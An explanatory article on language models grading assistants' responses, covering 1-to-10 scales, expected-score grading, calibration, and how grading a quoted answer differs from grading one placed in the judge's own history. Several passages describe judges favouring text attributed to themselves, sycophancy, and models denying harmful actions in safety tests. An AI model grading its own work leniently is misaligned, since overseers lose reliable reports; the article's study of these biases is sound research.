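# Language models as graders of assistants' responses: grading a quoted exchange and grading a conversation placed in the history

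## What does it mean to have a language model grade another assistant's response?

LLM-as-a-judge is the practice of using a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to evaluate text that an assistant has written. The judge is the model that evaluates the response, and the author is the model that wrote it. One model can be both. Researchers use judges to score benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions, and AI companies use them to search transcripts of their own models for signs of bad behaviour.

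A judge reads text and replies in text. Its input normally contains the author's task, the author's response and a rubric, which is a set of written criteria for each mark. Google Cloud's *Metric prompt templates for model-based evaluation* has a typical commercial version. The template first tells the judge to act as an expert evaluator, then sets out the criteria and the rubric, and ends with slots where a program pastes in the user's prompt and the response. In the coherence template, a 5 means that the writing flows seamlessly and has expert organisation, a 3 that its structure is recognisable but its cohesion could be stronger, and a 1 that it is highly illogical. The judge must explain its rating step by step and may pick only ratings in the rubric. A program then extracts the number from the reply.

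People use language models as judges because assistants often give answers that simple code can't check. A few lines of code can check the answer to a question that has one right answer, but not a travel blog post about Hawaii, which is one of the tasks that Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) set for assistants in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE score a text by its similarity to a reference text, and a task like this has no single reference. Human graders can do the work, and Zheng and colleagues treat their preferences as the gold standard, but they also call human evaluation "exceptionally slow and costly".

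In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) at RAND, a US research organisation, tested model graders on four collections of expert-graded tasks, including argumentative essays and long biology answers. In several cases, a model grader with one plain rubric was at least as accurate as nonexpert human graders and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. The results for human graders came from a small pilot that did not compare the model with experts, so the evidence for the savings is stronger than the evidence for equal accuracy.

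### One mark, or a choice between two

Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper, and an assistant recommends hot water and bleach. In scalar grading, the judge receives only that answer and returns a number on a fixed scale, perhaps 2 out of 10, with a note that hot water shrinks wool and bleach damages it. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the same answer as response A, along with a response B that recommends cold water and a mild detergent, and returns the letter B. The letter doesn't show whether B is a good answer or only less harmful than A.

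Many papers call scalar grading "pointwise scoring" or "single-answer grading". It is convenient because the work grows in proportion to the number of models. Pairwise comparison of *n* models needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs for every question, which is 15 pairs for six models and 4,950 for a hundred. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that a judge grading answers one at a time may miss subtle differences between them, and that absolute scores are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

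In pairwise comparison, a judge's verdict can depend on which answer comes first, a weakness usually called position bias. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges pairs of very similar answers in both orders, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in about 24%. Position bias is separate from any effect of where a single response appears in a conversation.

Often an evaluator has to give a response an absolute mark instead of comparing it with another. Dev and colleagues point out that a second response may not exist, or that the evaluator may need a finer scale than better and worse. *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that mark students' solutions to mathematics problems, lists reward modelling (scoring a model's outputs to train it), rubric-based grading and educational feedback as uses that need an absolute mark.

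### The mark from 1 to 10

The 1-to-10 version became widely known through MT-Bench, a benchmark that Zheng and colleagues introduced in June 2023. It has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories. For example, after the assistant writes the Hawaii blog post, the user asks it to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 marked each of a model's answers out of ten, and the model's score was the average of the 160 marks. LLaMA-13B, a model without chat training, got 2.61 and GPT-3.5 got 7.94. GPT-4, which was also the judge, got the highest score, 8.99.

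Zheng and colleagues gave the judge short instructions. They told it to be impartial, to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to write a brief explanation, and then to give a rating in a fixed format that a program could find. They did not define what a 5 or an 8 meant, so the instructions were more a list of considerations than a full rubric. The question and the answer appeared as quoted material, with markers showing where the answer started and ended. Zheng and colleagues contributed a systematic study of this method, which they had already tried in a blog post and which other groups were trying at about the same time.

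The format is still in use, though GPT-4 and its rivals of 2023 are long out of date. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a prompt that has the judge rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, followed by a pairwise prompt. Safety tests also use the scale. In October 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, launched an open-source toolbox called Petri. In Petri, an "auditor" model simulates a scenario for the model under test, and a judge then scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

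Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* describes the current edition, a collaboration with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute that comes with more than 170 starting scenarios and a judge that gives marks from 1 to 10. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* advises users to look at the differences between runs and put less weight on the absolute marks, on the grounds that judges are reasonably consistent within one rubric but not perfectly calibrated across the dimensions they score. That advice works only if the runs differ in nothing else that affects the marks, and the layout of the grading request can affect them.

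### How a chat model reads a conversation

A language model works by continuing a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that chat models work this way too. A developer stores a conversation as a list of messages, or turns, and gives each turn a role. The system role is for standing directions, the user role for the user's messages, and the assistant role for the model's messages. Before the model processes the conversation, a chat template joins the turns into one sequence and adds control tokens, which mark where a turn begins or ends and whose it is.

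The markers differ from model to model. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on Mistral-7B. One has markers around each user message and no special marker before the assistant's, while the other starts every turn with a role marker. In many templates, the sequence ends with a marker that opens a new assistant turn, and the model continues from there. If the developer leaves out that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The model can distinguish its own words from anyone else's only by the markers and the style and content of the text.

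The model also does not retain the conversation between requests. By default, the caller, meaning the person or program that sends the request, supplies the full history each time, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains. OpenAI likewise describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer the option of storing the history on their servers.

A caller who supplies the history can also invent it. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude and that they can write such messages themselves. On its reference page for *Create a conversation*, OpenAI describes messages in the assistant role as "presumed to have been generated by the model in previous interactions". In *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) use this in an experiment. They put the same text, which the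 model need not have written, in an assistant, a user or a system message, so that only the role differs. In their view, the source assigned by the role is still the one that matters for a model in use, because the context is its only record of what it wrote.

Anthropic recently limited how callers can change the earlier parts of a conversation. Claude models can return a thinking block, an encrypted record of the reasoning behind a response, which the caller sends back with the next request. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some of the newest models return an error if the caller has changed anything before such a block. The rule covers all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it covers only accounts created on or after 31 August 2026. Callers can avoid the error by agreeing to have the block dropped. A grader can still make up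 a history, because an assistant turn that someone wrote from scratch has no thinking block to check.

### Two meanings of "prefill"

Prefill is text that the caller writes into an assistant turn, so that the model reads it as its own output. The word has two uses.

In one of them, the caller writes a complete earlier turn. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) do this in *Self-Attribution Bias* by placing a piece of code or a proposed action in a previous assistant turn and following it with a user turn that asks for a rating. The judge then begins its verdict in a new assistant turn.

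In the other use, the caller writes only the opening words of the model's answer, and the model continues from where they stop. In Anthropic's example, a multiple-choice question asks for the Latin for "ant", the caller supplies "The answer is (", and Claude adds the letter C. Similarly, someone who wants only a rating from a judge could start its reply with "Rating:".

Anthropic uses "prefill" only for the opening words of a reply, and says that an assistant message anywhere except at the end of the list "isn't a prefill". Khullar and colleagues use the word for both. Anthropic's API accepts prefilled opening words only for Claude 4.5 and earlier models and returns an error for all others. Users can still give newer models earlier assistant messages that the models didn't write, and Anthropic's own example of a hand-written one runs on Claude Opus 5.5.

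### Whose response it is

A response is the judge model's own if the judge generated it, and foreign if another model or a person wrote it. Because the caller controls the history, a response's place in the conversation can vary independently of its origin. The caller can copy another model's answer into the judge's assistant turn, or quote the judge's own answer in a user turn as if someone else had written it. Khullar and colleagues make roughly the same distinction between on-policy and off-policy evaluation, but their "on-policy" covers only what the model generated during the current interaction. Under the definition used here, an answer the judge gave in an earlier conversation is still its own response.

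A judge might give 8 to its own answer, which appears in its own turn, and 6 to another assistant's answer, which is quoted under that assistant's name. The first answer may be better. If it isn't, any of three effects, or a mixture of them, could explain the gap.

Self-attribution bias is a judge's tendency to grade the same text more favourably when the conversation presents it as the judge's own, for instance by placing it in an assistant turn.

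The label effect is a change in the grade caused by a statement of who wrote the text. For example, in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented the same item to judges as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model".

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to grade its own writing above equally good writing by others, even when nobody has named an author.

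An experimenter can test for self-attribution bias or the label effect using identical text throughout. Self-preference is harder to test for because the test must compare texts by different authors, and someone must first establish that the texts are equally good.

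## How does a model arrive at a mark from 1 to 10, and how much does the mark mean?

A judge writes its reply one token at a time. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program picks one. When the reply reaches the place for the mark, most of the probability falls on a few numbers, for example 0.2 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8. A reader of the reply sees only the number the program picked.

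Under greedy decoding, the program takes the most likely token, which here is always 7. Under sampling, it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same request returns a 6 in a fifth of calls, a 7 in half of them and an 8 in the rest. The temperature setting controls how strongly the draw favours the likelier tokens.

Expected-score grading skips the draw and uses all the probabilities. The expected score is the sum of each mark *s* times its probability *p*(*s*):

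expected score = Σ *s* × *p*(*s*)

In the example, the expected score is 6 × 0.2 + 7 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.3 = 7.1. Suppose a second response gets a probability of 0.4 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.1 on 8. Its most likely mark is also 7, but its expected score is 6.7. The two responses tie under greedy decoding, but the expected scores show that the judge rates the first slightly higher.

The method goes back at least to *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which used it to grade summaries and dialogue. Liu and colleagues had noticed that one digit, such as 3 on a scale from 1 to 5, often dominated the marks, and that models gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, which caused many ties. GPT-4's token probabilities weren't available at the time, so they sampled 20 replies per item and used the frequencies instead. The method raised GPT-4's rank correlation with human marks on summaries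 only slightly, from 0.502 to 0.514, and GPT-3.5's from 0.346 to 0.401.

Later evidence for the expected score is stronger. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, gave four judge models pairs of responses for which people had already chosen the better one. The expected score beat the most likely mark in 92 of 120 comparisons. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time from 1 to 9, without explanations, using the expected score instead of the most likely mark raised its accuracy on one benchmark from 84% to 88%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B improved from 72% to 79%. Part of the gain came from ties. The most likely marks were tied in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and in those pairs the expected score still identified the better response about 70% of the time. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, found the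 same advantage in most of their runs with small open models.

Researchers still average the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the judge gives it. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow training, uses GPT-4o to score answers from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. If GPT-4o gives a 60% probability to 30 and a 40% probability to 40, the answer gets 34.

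The method needs access to the probabilities, which not every provider gives. Some models also split "10" into the tokens "1" and "0", so a program that reads only the first token cannot distinguish a mark of 10 from a mark of 1.

### Why marks bunch together

Judges use only a small part of the scale. In an experiment on file names, Popov (2026, *Same Text, Different Filename*) asked three recent models to rate the writing in four documents from 0 to 10, to one decimal place. All 10,944 marks lay between 2.5 and 6.8. Three values (3.5, 4.5 and 5.8) made up 76% of the replies from Claude Sonnet 5.5.

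Some of this comes from the material. Popov chose texts that were "not very good" to keep the marks away from the top of the scale, and a perfectly consistent judge would give four documents at most four different marks. Better evidence that judges favour certain numbers comes from *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which kept the responses, criteria and judge fixed and changed only the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5-mini gave a 5.0 in 78.9% of 2,284 cases. On a deliberately odd scale from 6.2 to 7.2, its most common mark was 7.0, at 58.5%. Because 7.0 is only four fifths of the way up that scale, the same responses looked worse once the researchers converted both sets of marks to a common range. A likely reason for the preference for 7.0 is that models' training text contains far more round ratings than odd ones, though Kim and colleagues leave the cause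 open.

Judges also mark generously when they have nothing to compare a response with. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), responses that had won a comparison often got more than 8 out of 10, and those that had lost got only slightly less. The paper suggests this is because most answers look strong in isolation.

In other settings, the marks cluster towards the middle. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges avoided both ends of the scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compares judges with human markers on essays from ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked from 0 to 1000. On average, the judges gave the weakest fifth of essays 62 points more than people did, and the strongest fifth 216 points less. But among four further sets of essays, this compression was clear in two, absent in one and reversed in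 one.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), in which models graded answers from the Thai bar exam, reports an extreme case. In 15 gradings, Claude Haiku 4.5 used only two different marks, 3.5 and 7.5, although it justified them with coherent legal analysis. Its average over a larger set of 150 gradings was 5.03, between its two usual marks.

A 7 from a judge therefore means little unless we know what other marks that judge gives. The same is true of differences between marks. Half a point is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's average marks for Popov's best and worst documents were only 1.9 points apart, so half a point is about a quarter of that gap.

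### The choice of scale

If judges favour certain numbers, some scales may suit them better than others. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students marked all 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on each scale, in sessions about a week or more apart. Six models, among them GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked the same items without reasoning first. People and models could use fractions on all three scales.

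The researchers then compared the average human mark for each item with the average model mark, using a statistic that equals 1 when the two match exactly. Agreement was highest on 0 to 5 and lowest on 0 to 10:

| Items | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| Moral choices (MoralChoice) | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
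| Toxicity (ToxiGen) | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Summaries (SummEval) | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Assistants' answers (MT-Bench) | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

It is hard to say why the 0 to 10 scale did worst. The number of steps can't be the reason, because every scale allowed fractions and 0 to 100 did almost as well as 0 to 5. The human markers may have contributed to the result as much as the models did, since they agreed with one another slightly less on 0 to 10 than on the other scales, while the models agreed slightly more. The ranking of the scales also varied when the researchers reran two of the models at four temperatures. The 0 to 5 scale came first or joint first in six of the eight runs, and 0 to 10 came last in five.

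The study is only weak evidence against grading from 1 to 10 with a good rubric. It did not test a scale that starts at 1, and most of its prompts listed things to consider without explaining what each mark meant. The MT-Bench prompt did describe the marks, in bands from poor to excellent, and MT-Bench, the benchmark closest to grading an assistant's response, was the only one on which the 0-to-10 scale came first. That result rests on 25 items and could easily be luck, but it gives no reason to think that a well-described scale from 1 to 10 is bad.

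Other results suggest that the best range depends on the task. Liu, James and colleagues tried five ranges, from 1–3 up to 1–100, in 30 combinations of judge and dataset, and each range, including 1–10, was the best in at least one. Doubling the marks from a 0-to-5 run doesn't make them comparable with marks out of ten. When Kim and colleagues moved from 0–5 to 0–10 on one benchmark of open-ended questions, the average for identical responses fell from 97.4% of the maximum to 93.3%. Stronger judges were generally steadier. When the range changed from 0–5 to an awkward 0.74–1.48, GPT-5.4's marks moved by more than a tenth of the scale in 12.7% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B's in 99.1%.

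### What the instructions change

Descriptions of what each mark means, often called anchors, bring a judge's marks closer to those people give. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025) had GPT-4o grade responses from 1 to 5 with a model answer and a description of every mark. Its correlation with human marks was 0.666. This fell to 0.591 without the descriptions, and to 0.487 without the model answer as well. With both removed, Llama 3.1 70B's correlation fell further, from 0.641 to 0.346. Describing only marks 1 and 5 worked about as well as describing all five, but the study did not test this on a scale from 1 to 10, where eight marks would be left undescribed.

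The description of the top mark seems to matter a lot. Kim and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to give the top mark to any fully correct or excellent response. On mathematics problems with the 6.2-to-7.2 scale, the share of marks that differed from the 0-to-5 result by more than a tenth of the range fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On open-ended questions it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%. A judge can tell whether a sum is fully correct more easily than whether a piece of advice is excellent.

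Many prompts ask the judge to reason in writing before it gives a mark. This helps when the prompt includes neither criteria nor a model answer. In that case, the correlation between GPT-4o's marks and people's was 0.422 when it gave the mark straight away and 0.487 when it reasoned first. When the prompt included both, Yamauchi and colleagues found almost no difference (0.664 and 0.666).

Written reasoning can even make marks worse, because it narrows the judge's probabilities. Once the judge has written a paragraph about a response's faults, a low mark is the likely continuation, and other marks that were plausible before become very unlikely. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning cut the average spread of GPT-4o's probabilities from about 10% of the scale to 4%, and that judges using expected scores did better without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. These were short explanations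 from models that are now old, so the result may not carry over to current models that reason at length. But for any model, probabilities read off after one piece of reasoning reflect only the doubt that remains after it. To capture the rest, a grader has to generate the whole reply several times and average the marks.

Yamauchi and colleagues found that the average of five sampled marks correlated with human marks at 0.666, against 0.635 for greedy decoding. The median and the majority vote fell between the two, probably because they lose the fraction that an average keeps when a judge's marks are split between 4 and 5.

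Telling a judge to be strict lowers its marks but does not necessarily improve them. Overton, in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran a small test with 400 items, explanations by four models, and one judge, GPT-OSS 120B, which chose among five described levels. Adding three lines that told the judge to be harsh but fair lowered most of the averages and spread the marks out, but the effect was very uneven. For coherence, the average for GPT-OSS's own explanations fell from 4.86 to 3.63, from level with the other models to clearly last, while marks for relevance stayed at or near 5 for every model. Overton did not compare either set of marks with human grades, so it is unclear whether the stricter judge marked down real flaws or just followed the instruction to be harsh.

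### Noise and bias

A mark can be wrong because of noise, which varies at random from call to call, or because of bias, which pushes in the same direction every time. One can write a single mark as

mark = *q* + *b* + *e*

where *q* is the mark that the response deserves under the rubric, *b* is the bias and *e* is the noise, which averages zero. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average of *n* independent calls has noise of only σ/√*n*. The bias *b* stays as it was. The calls do have to be separate conversations, since earlier marks left in the context can affect later ones.

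In the first example above, with probabilities of 0.2 on 6, 0.5 on 7 and 0.3 on 8, a single sampled mark has a standard deviation of 0.7. The average of the marks from 49 calls has a standard deviation of 0.1. Current models' marks can vary less than a single mark in that example. For a given document and file name in Popov's experiment, 95% of GPT-6.1 Sol's marks fell within about 0.3 points of their average, and most of Claude Sonnet 5.5's and Gemini 4 Argon's fell within 0.5 to 0.7.

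A model's marks can be consistent without being accurate. Greedy decoding removes the random variation between repeated marks but leaves any bias in place. When Yamauchi and colleagues removed the criteria from GPT-4o's instructions, its repeated marks agreed with one another about as well as before (0.908 and 0.909, where 1 is perfect agreement), but its agreement with people dropped.

The plainest bias is severity. On the ENEM essays, the judges in *LLM Judges as Raters* ranged from 30 points above the human marks, for Llama 3.3 70B, to 189 points below, for Claude Sonnet 4.6. More calls to either model would only have measured its severity more precisely. A researcher can correct for severity with a set of items that people have already marked. Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, did this for judges that rated conversations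 from 0 to 10, and recommend a set of 32. They shift and stretch each judge's marks until the average and the spread match those of the human marks:

adjusted mark = human average + (mark − judge's average) × (human spread ÷ judge's spread)

This puts different judges on one scale. It doesn't change the order of the conversations, so it can't correct a judge's poor ranking. The best judge in their test had a rank correlation of only 0.32 with the participants' own reports.

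Averaging the marks of several judges helps only modestly, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Across the six small models that Liu, James and colleagues combined, the errors had an average correlation of 0.78. If the errors are equally large, averaging *m* judges multiplies the error variance by ρ + (1 − ρ)/*m*, where ρ is the correlation. For six judges that comes to 0.82, which shrinks the typical error by about 10%, compared with 59% if their errors were uncorrelated.

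Comparing two runs by the same judge cancels out only the bias that both runs share. Suppose that a change in the layout of the request moves the probabilities of the marks 6, 7 and 8 from 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The expected score rises from 7.1 to 7.3, but greedy decoding gives 7 both times because 7 is still the most likely mark. With ten sampled marks per layout, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.3, so a shift of 0.2 is hard to distinguish from sampling noise. Reducing the standard error to 0.1 takes about 90 marks per layout.

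## How do direct grading and history grading differ?

Suppose a user asks an assistant when the Berlin Wall went up and came down. The assistant replies, "The Berlin Wall went up in 1961 and came down in 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed." The first date is right, but the Wall came down in November 1989. The assistant has probably confused the fall of the Wall with the Soviet collapse.

A caller wants a mark from 1 to 10 for factual correctness. Under the rubric, an answer gets 1–2 if it is wrong throughout, 3–4 if it is mostly wrong, 5–6 if it is partly right but has a serious error, 7–8 if it has small slips, and 9–10 if it is fully correct. A mark of 5 or 6 seems fair.

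### Three layouts

In direct grading, the caller opens a new conversation with one user turn. The turn begins, "Here is a user's question and an assistant's answer. Rate the correctness of the answer from 1 to 10, using the rubric below." The rubric, the question and the answer follow, each under its own heading. The judge writes its rating in the first assistant turn.

In history grading, the first user turn contains only the question about the Wall. The answer follows in an assistant turn, without a heading or quotation marks. The next user turn contains the instruction "Now rate the correctness of the answer above from 1 to 10, using the rubric below" and the same rubric. The judge gives its mark in a new assistant turn.

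In a third layout, same-reply grading, a single user turn contains the question and the instruction "Then rate the correctness of your answer from 1 to 10, using the rubric below." The judge writes both the answer and the mark in one assistant turn.

| | Direct grading | History grading | Same-reply grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the question | Quoted in the user turn | An earlier user turn | The user turn |
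| Place of the answer | Quoted in the same user turn | An earlier assistant turn | The turn that the judge is still writing |
| Possible authors | Anyone | Anyone | Normally only the judge |

These layouts follow those Khullar and colleagues used for computer code, with one rubric for all three. In same-reply grading, the judge may write a different answer each time, and sometimes a correct one. To compare marks for the same text, Khullar and colleagues recorded what a model wrote in this layout and then put it into an earlier assistant turn.

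### Why people use each format

Commercial templates usually quote the response. Google Cloud puts it under the heading "AI-generated Response". AWS's *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.5* lists the judge prompts that Amazon's Bedrock service uses with that model, and these also have slots for the question and the response. When the response is quoted, any judge can grade a response by any author, and the caller decides what the judge sees.

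A follow-up question is simpler to add, because once an assistant has finished a task, a developer needs only one more message to get a mark. It is also cheap, because the provider can reuse the computation it has already done on the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists prices of $8 per million tokens of fresh input and $0.20 per million tokens of stored input. At those prices, rereading a 100,000-token coding session for a follow-up costs 2 cents, while sending it to a new conversation costs 80 cents. The discount applies only if the same model continues the same conversation, so it encourages developers to have models grade their own work.

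Limits on prefilling hardly affect history grading, because the last message in the request comes from the user. They prevent most tests of same-reply grading with a fixed answer, because the caller would have to write the Berlin Wall answer into the start of the judge's reply and let the judge continue with the mark. Claude Opus 4.5 still accepts such a prefill, but Anthropic has deprecated that model and turns off its extended thinking when a request contains a prefill. Khullar and colleagues add that, for models that reason before they reply, the judge's reasoning about the mark would not match reasoning about an answer it never wrote.

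Google's Gemini models attach encrypted "thought signatures" to their replies. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, a caller can send back an ordinary text turn without one, though performance may degrade. Gemini 3 models reject tool calls without a signature, but check only calls made since the user's latest text message. A grading request is a text message from the user, so a made-up history with tool calls should pass the check.

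### What changes besides the apparent author

If the Berlin Wall answer gets 5 in direct grading and 6 in history grading, the judge may be lenient towards text in its own turn. But at least five other things differ between the two methods, and any of them could have raised the score.

Khullar and colleagues worded the request differently in each layout: "a proposed code patch" in direct grading, "the above patch" in history grading and "your patch" in same-reply grading. A judge might look harder for faults in a proposal than in finished work, and "your" explicitly identifies the author, which could add a label effect. In their computer-use tests, the direct request was about an action the model might take, while the requests in the other layouts were about an action it had apparently already taken.

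*RankJudge* (2026), a generator of test conversations for judges, warns that judges can be sensitive to phrasing. Some prompt templates are also faulty. AWS's listed prompt for checking correctness without a reference response tells the judge to compare the response with one, but has no slot for it.

A caller can reduce this problem by using the same rubric and the same phrase, such as "the assistant's answer about the Berlin Wall", in both formats. Trying several wordings of each request also helps. Khullar and colleagues varied the wording of their direct requests, using phrases such as "objectively judge this", and saw only minor changes, so wording probably mattered little in their experiments.

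**Delimiters.** In direct grading, the prompt has to show where the answer starts and ends. Most of the AWS prompts use plain labels such as "Question:" and "Response:", but one of the completeness prompts encloses each part in XML tags. A plain label doesn't show where the response ends. If the assistant's answer had ended with "Both dates are confirmed", a judge might mistake that sentence for a note from the caller and give a higher mark. This mistake is less likely in history grading, because the chat template marks the end of the turn. A label can also reveal the author, as "AI-generated Response" does.

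Using identical delimiters in both formats is hard because an assistant doesn't normally put tags around its own answer. The caller can instead measure how much delimiters matter by running direct grading with two delimiter styles. If the mark changes by 0.3 between them, delimiters alone could explain a difference of 0.3 between direct and history grading. The answer itself should be identical in both formats, including its line breaks.

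**The system prompt.** A direct grading request often has its own system prompt, or opens with a persona such as Google Cloud's "expert evaluator". A follow-up usually keeps the system prompt the assistant answered under. If that prompt told the assistant to be a warm, encouraging tutor, the judge might give the Berlin Wall answer a 7 because it got one date right. A system prompt also carries more weight than an ordinary instruction. OpenAI states that system and developer instructions take precedence over those in user turns.

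The simplest fix is to use the same system prompt in both formats, or none, and put all the grading instructions in the user turn. Replacing the system prompt of a real conversation can trigger the error that Anthropic returns for changes made before a thinking block. On several of Anthropic's newest models, the caller can instead add a system message after the last user turn. This message has the same authority as the original system prompt, and because it comes at the end, Anthropic can still reuse the stored computation for everything before it.

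History grading shows the judge the whole conversation by default, while in direct grading the caller has to choose what to quote. Suppose the user had said earlier, "I only need the years, in one sentence." A judge that sees only the question might mark the answer down for leaving out the month and the background, especially under a rubric for helpfulness, but a judge that also sees the earlier instruction has no reason to.

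Existing judge prompts vary a lot in how much of the conversation they quote. The one in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) quotes the full conversation between start and end markers and states what the user wanted. The one in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) includes the user's messages up to the current round but omits the assistant's earlier replies. To be comparable with history grading, a direct grading request should quote the whole conversation, including any system prompt the judge would see in the history.

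The judge's earlier reasoning is easier to overlook. OpenAI tells developers to send back the model's complete output, including encrypted reasoning, and some models can read the reasoning from earlier turns. A judge that can read why it wrote "1991" sees a justification that a quoted answer doesn't include. A hand-written assistant turn has no such reasoning, so the caller should also remove the reasoning from the judge's real turns.

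Direct grading looks like an assessment task, with a text, a rubric and an instruction to evaluate. In history grading, the request looks like a user's next message in an ordinary chat. Models may behave differently in the two situations. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found that models accepted an argument against their original answer more often when a user raised it as a rebuttal than when the answer and the same argument appeared together for evaluation.

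This evidence is indirect, because a neutral request for a mark contains no argument, and it doesn't show which way the mark would move. A judge might defend the answer it appears to have given, or it might take the request as a hint that the user has found a mistake. It might also skip the mark and apologise for the wrong date. Khullar and colleagues had a similar problem in their computer-use tests, where some models either refused to accept that they had taken a harmful action or substituted a safer one. The researchers left those cases out of the comparison. If the omitted judges would have given the harshest marks, the remaining marks look too lenient.

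Telling the judge to treat the conversation as a transcript by a third party might make history grading more like an assessment. Hong, Byun and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues*, found that having models adopt a third-person perspective cut their tendency to give in to users by up to 63.8% in debates. But the instruction also weakens the suggestion that the judge wrote the answer, so it may remove part of the effect the experimenter wants to measure.

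A better control keeps the follow-up and changes only the role of the turn that contains the answer. The user pastes in the question and the answer, a fixed assistant turn says "Understood", and the user then asks for the mark in the same words as in history grading. The answer appears earlier in the conversation in both cases, in a user turn in the control and in an assistant turn in history grading. Without a control like this, role and position change together. Tsui (2025) faced this problem in *Self-Correction Bench* when testing whether models correct the same error in their own turn and in a user's message, and therefore makes claims about conversational role but not authorship.

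### Direct grading is not neutral

A user turn, like an assistant turn, has an apparent author, so when direct grading and history grading give different marks, the one from direct grading isn't necessarily correct. In one of Tsui's examples, the user message asks for the answer to 1 + 1 and continues, "The answer is 3." Nothing in it suggests that anyone but the user made the mistake, and the model politely corrects the user.

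If the caller pasted in the Berlin Wall answer without a heading, the judge could misread it in the same way. A judge that mistakes the answer for the user's homework might grade it leniently, since models can flatter users who say they wrote a text, or might correct it like a teacher and dwell on the wrong date. A higher mark in history grading could therefore mean that the judge was lenient there or unusually strict in direct grading.

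Saying that "an assistant" wrote the answer makes this misreading less likely, but it may cause a label effect because it names an author. By default, Khullar and colleagues presented the text as an unlabelled solution or as the work of an unspecified source, which avoids the label but makes the misreading more likely. Since neither choice is neutral, it makes sense to run both.

### The format shift

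The format shift is the mark that a response gets in history grading minus the mark that the same response gets in direct grading:

format shift = average mark in history grading − average mark in direct grading

In this example with invented marks, the judge wrote the Berlin Wall answer itself, and the caller requests five marks in each format. Direct grading returns 5, 5, 6, 5 and 6, which average 5.4. History grading returns 6, 7, 6, 6 and 7, which average 6.4. The format shift is 6.4 − 5.4 = +1.0.

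Khullar and colleagues calculate the same kind of difference, with the self-attributed rating first. A positive shift means a more favourable mark on a correctness scale but a less favourable one on a risk scale, where 10 is the most dangerous.

### Separating the causes with a two-by-two design

To find out how much of the shift depends on who really wrote the answer, an experimenter can repeat the comparison with a foreign response. Suppose another model wrote, "It was built in 1961 and fell in 1991, along with the Soviet Union." This answer has the same correct date and the same mistake. The judge grades each answer in both places, which gives four averages. All the marks in this table are invented:

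| | Quoted in the user's turn | Placed in the assistant's turn | Format shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own response | 5.4 | 6.4 | +1.0 |
| Foreign response | 5.2 | 5.6 | +0.4 |

The foreign response gains 0.4 from the change of format, although the judge didn't write it. Differences in wording, delimiters and context could cause this, and so could leniency towards anything in an assistant turn. One can write the two shifts as

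own shift = *L* + *R* + *A*

foreign shift = *L* + *R*

where *L* is the combined effect of the other differences in layout, *R* is the effect of the assistant role on any text, and *A* is the extra effect when the judge really wrote the text. Subtracting one shift from the other leaves *A* = 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

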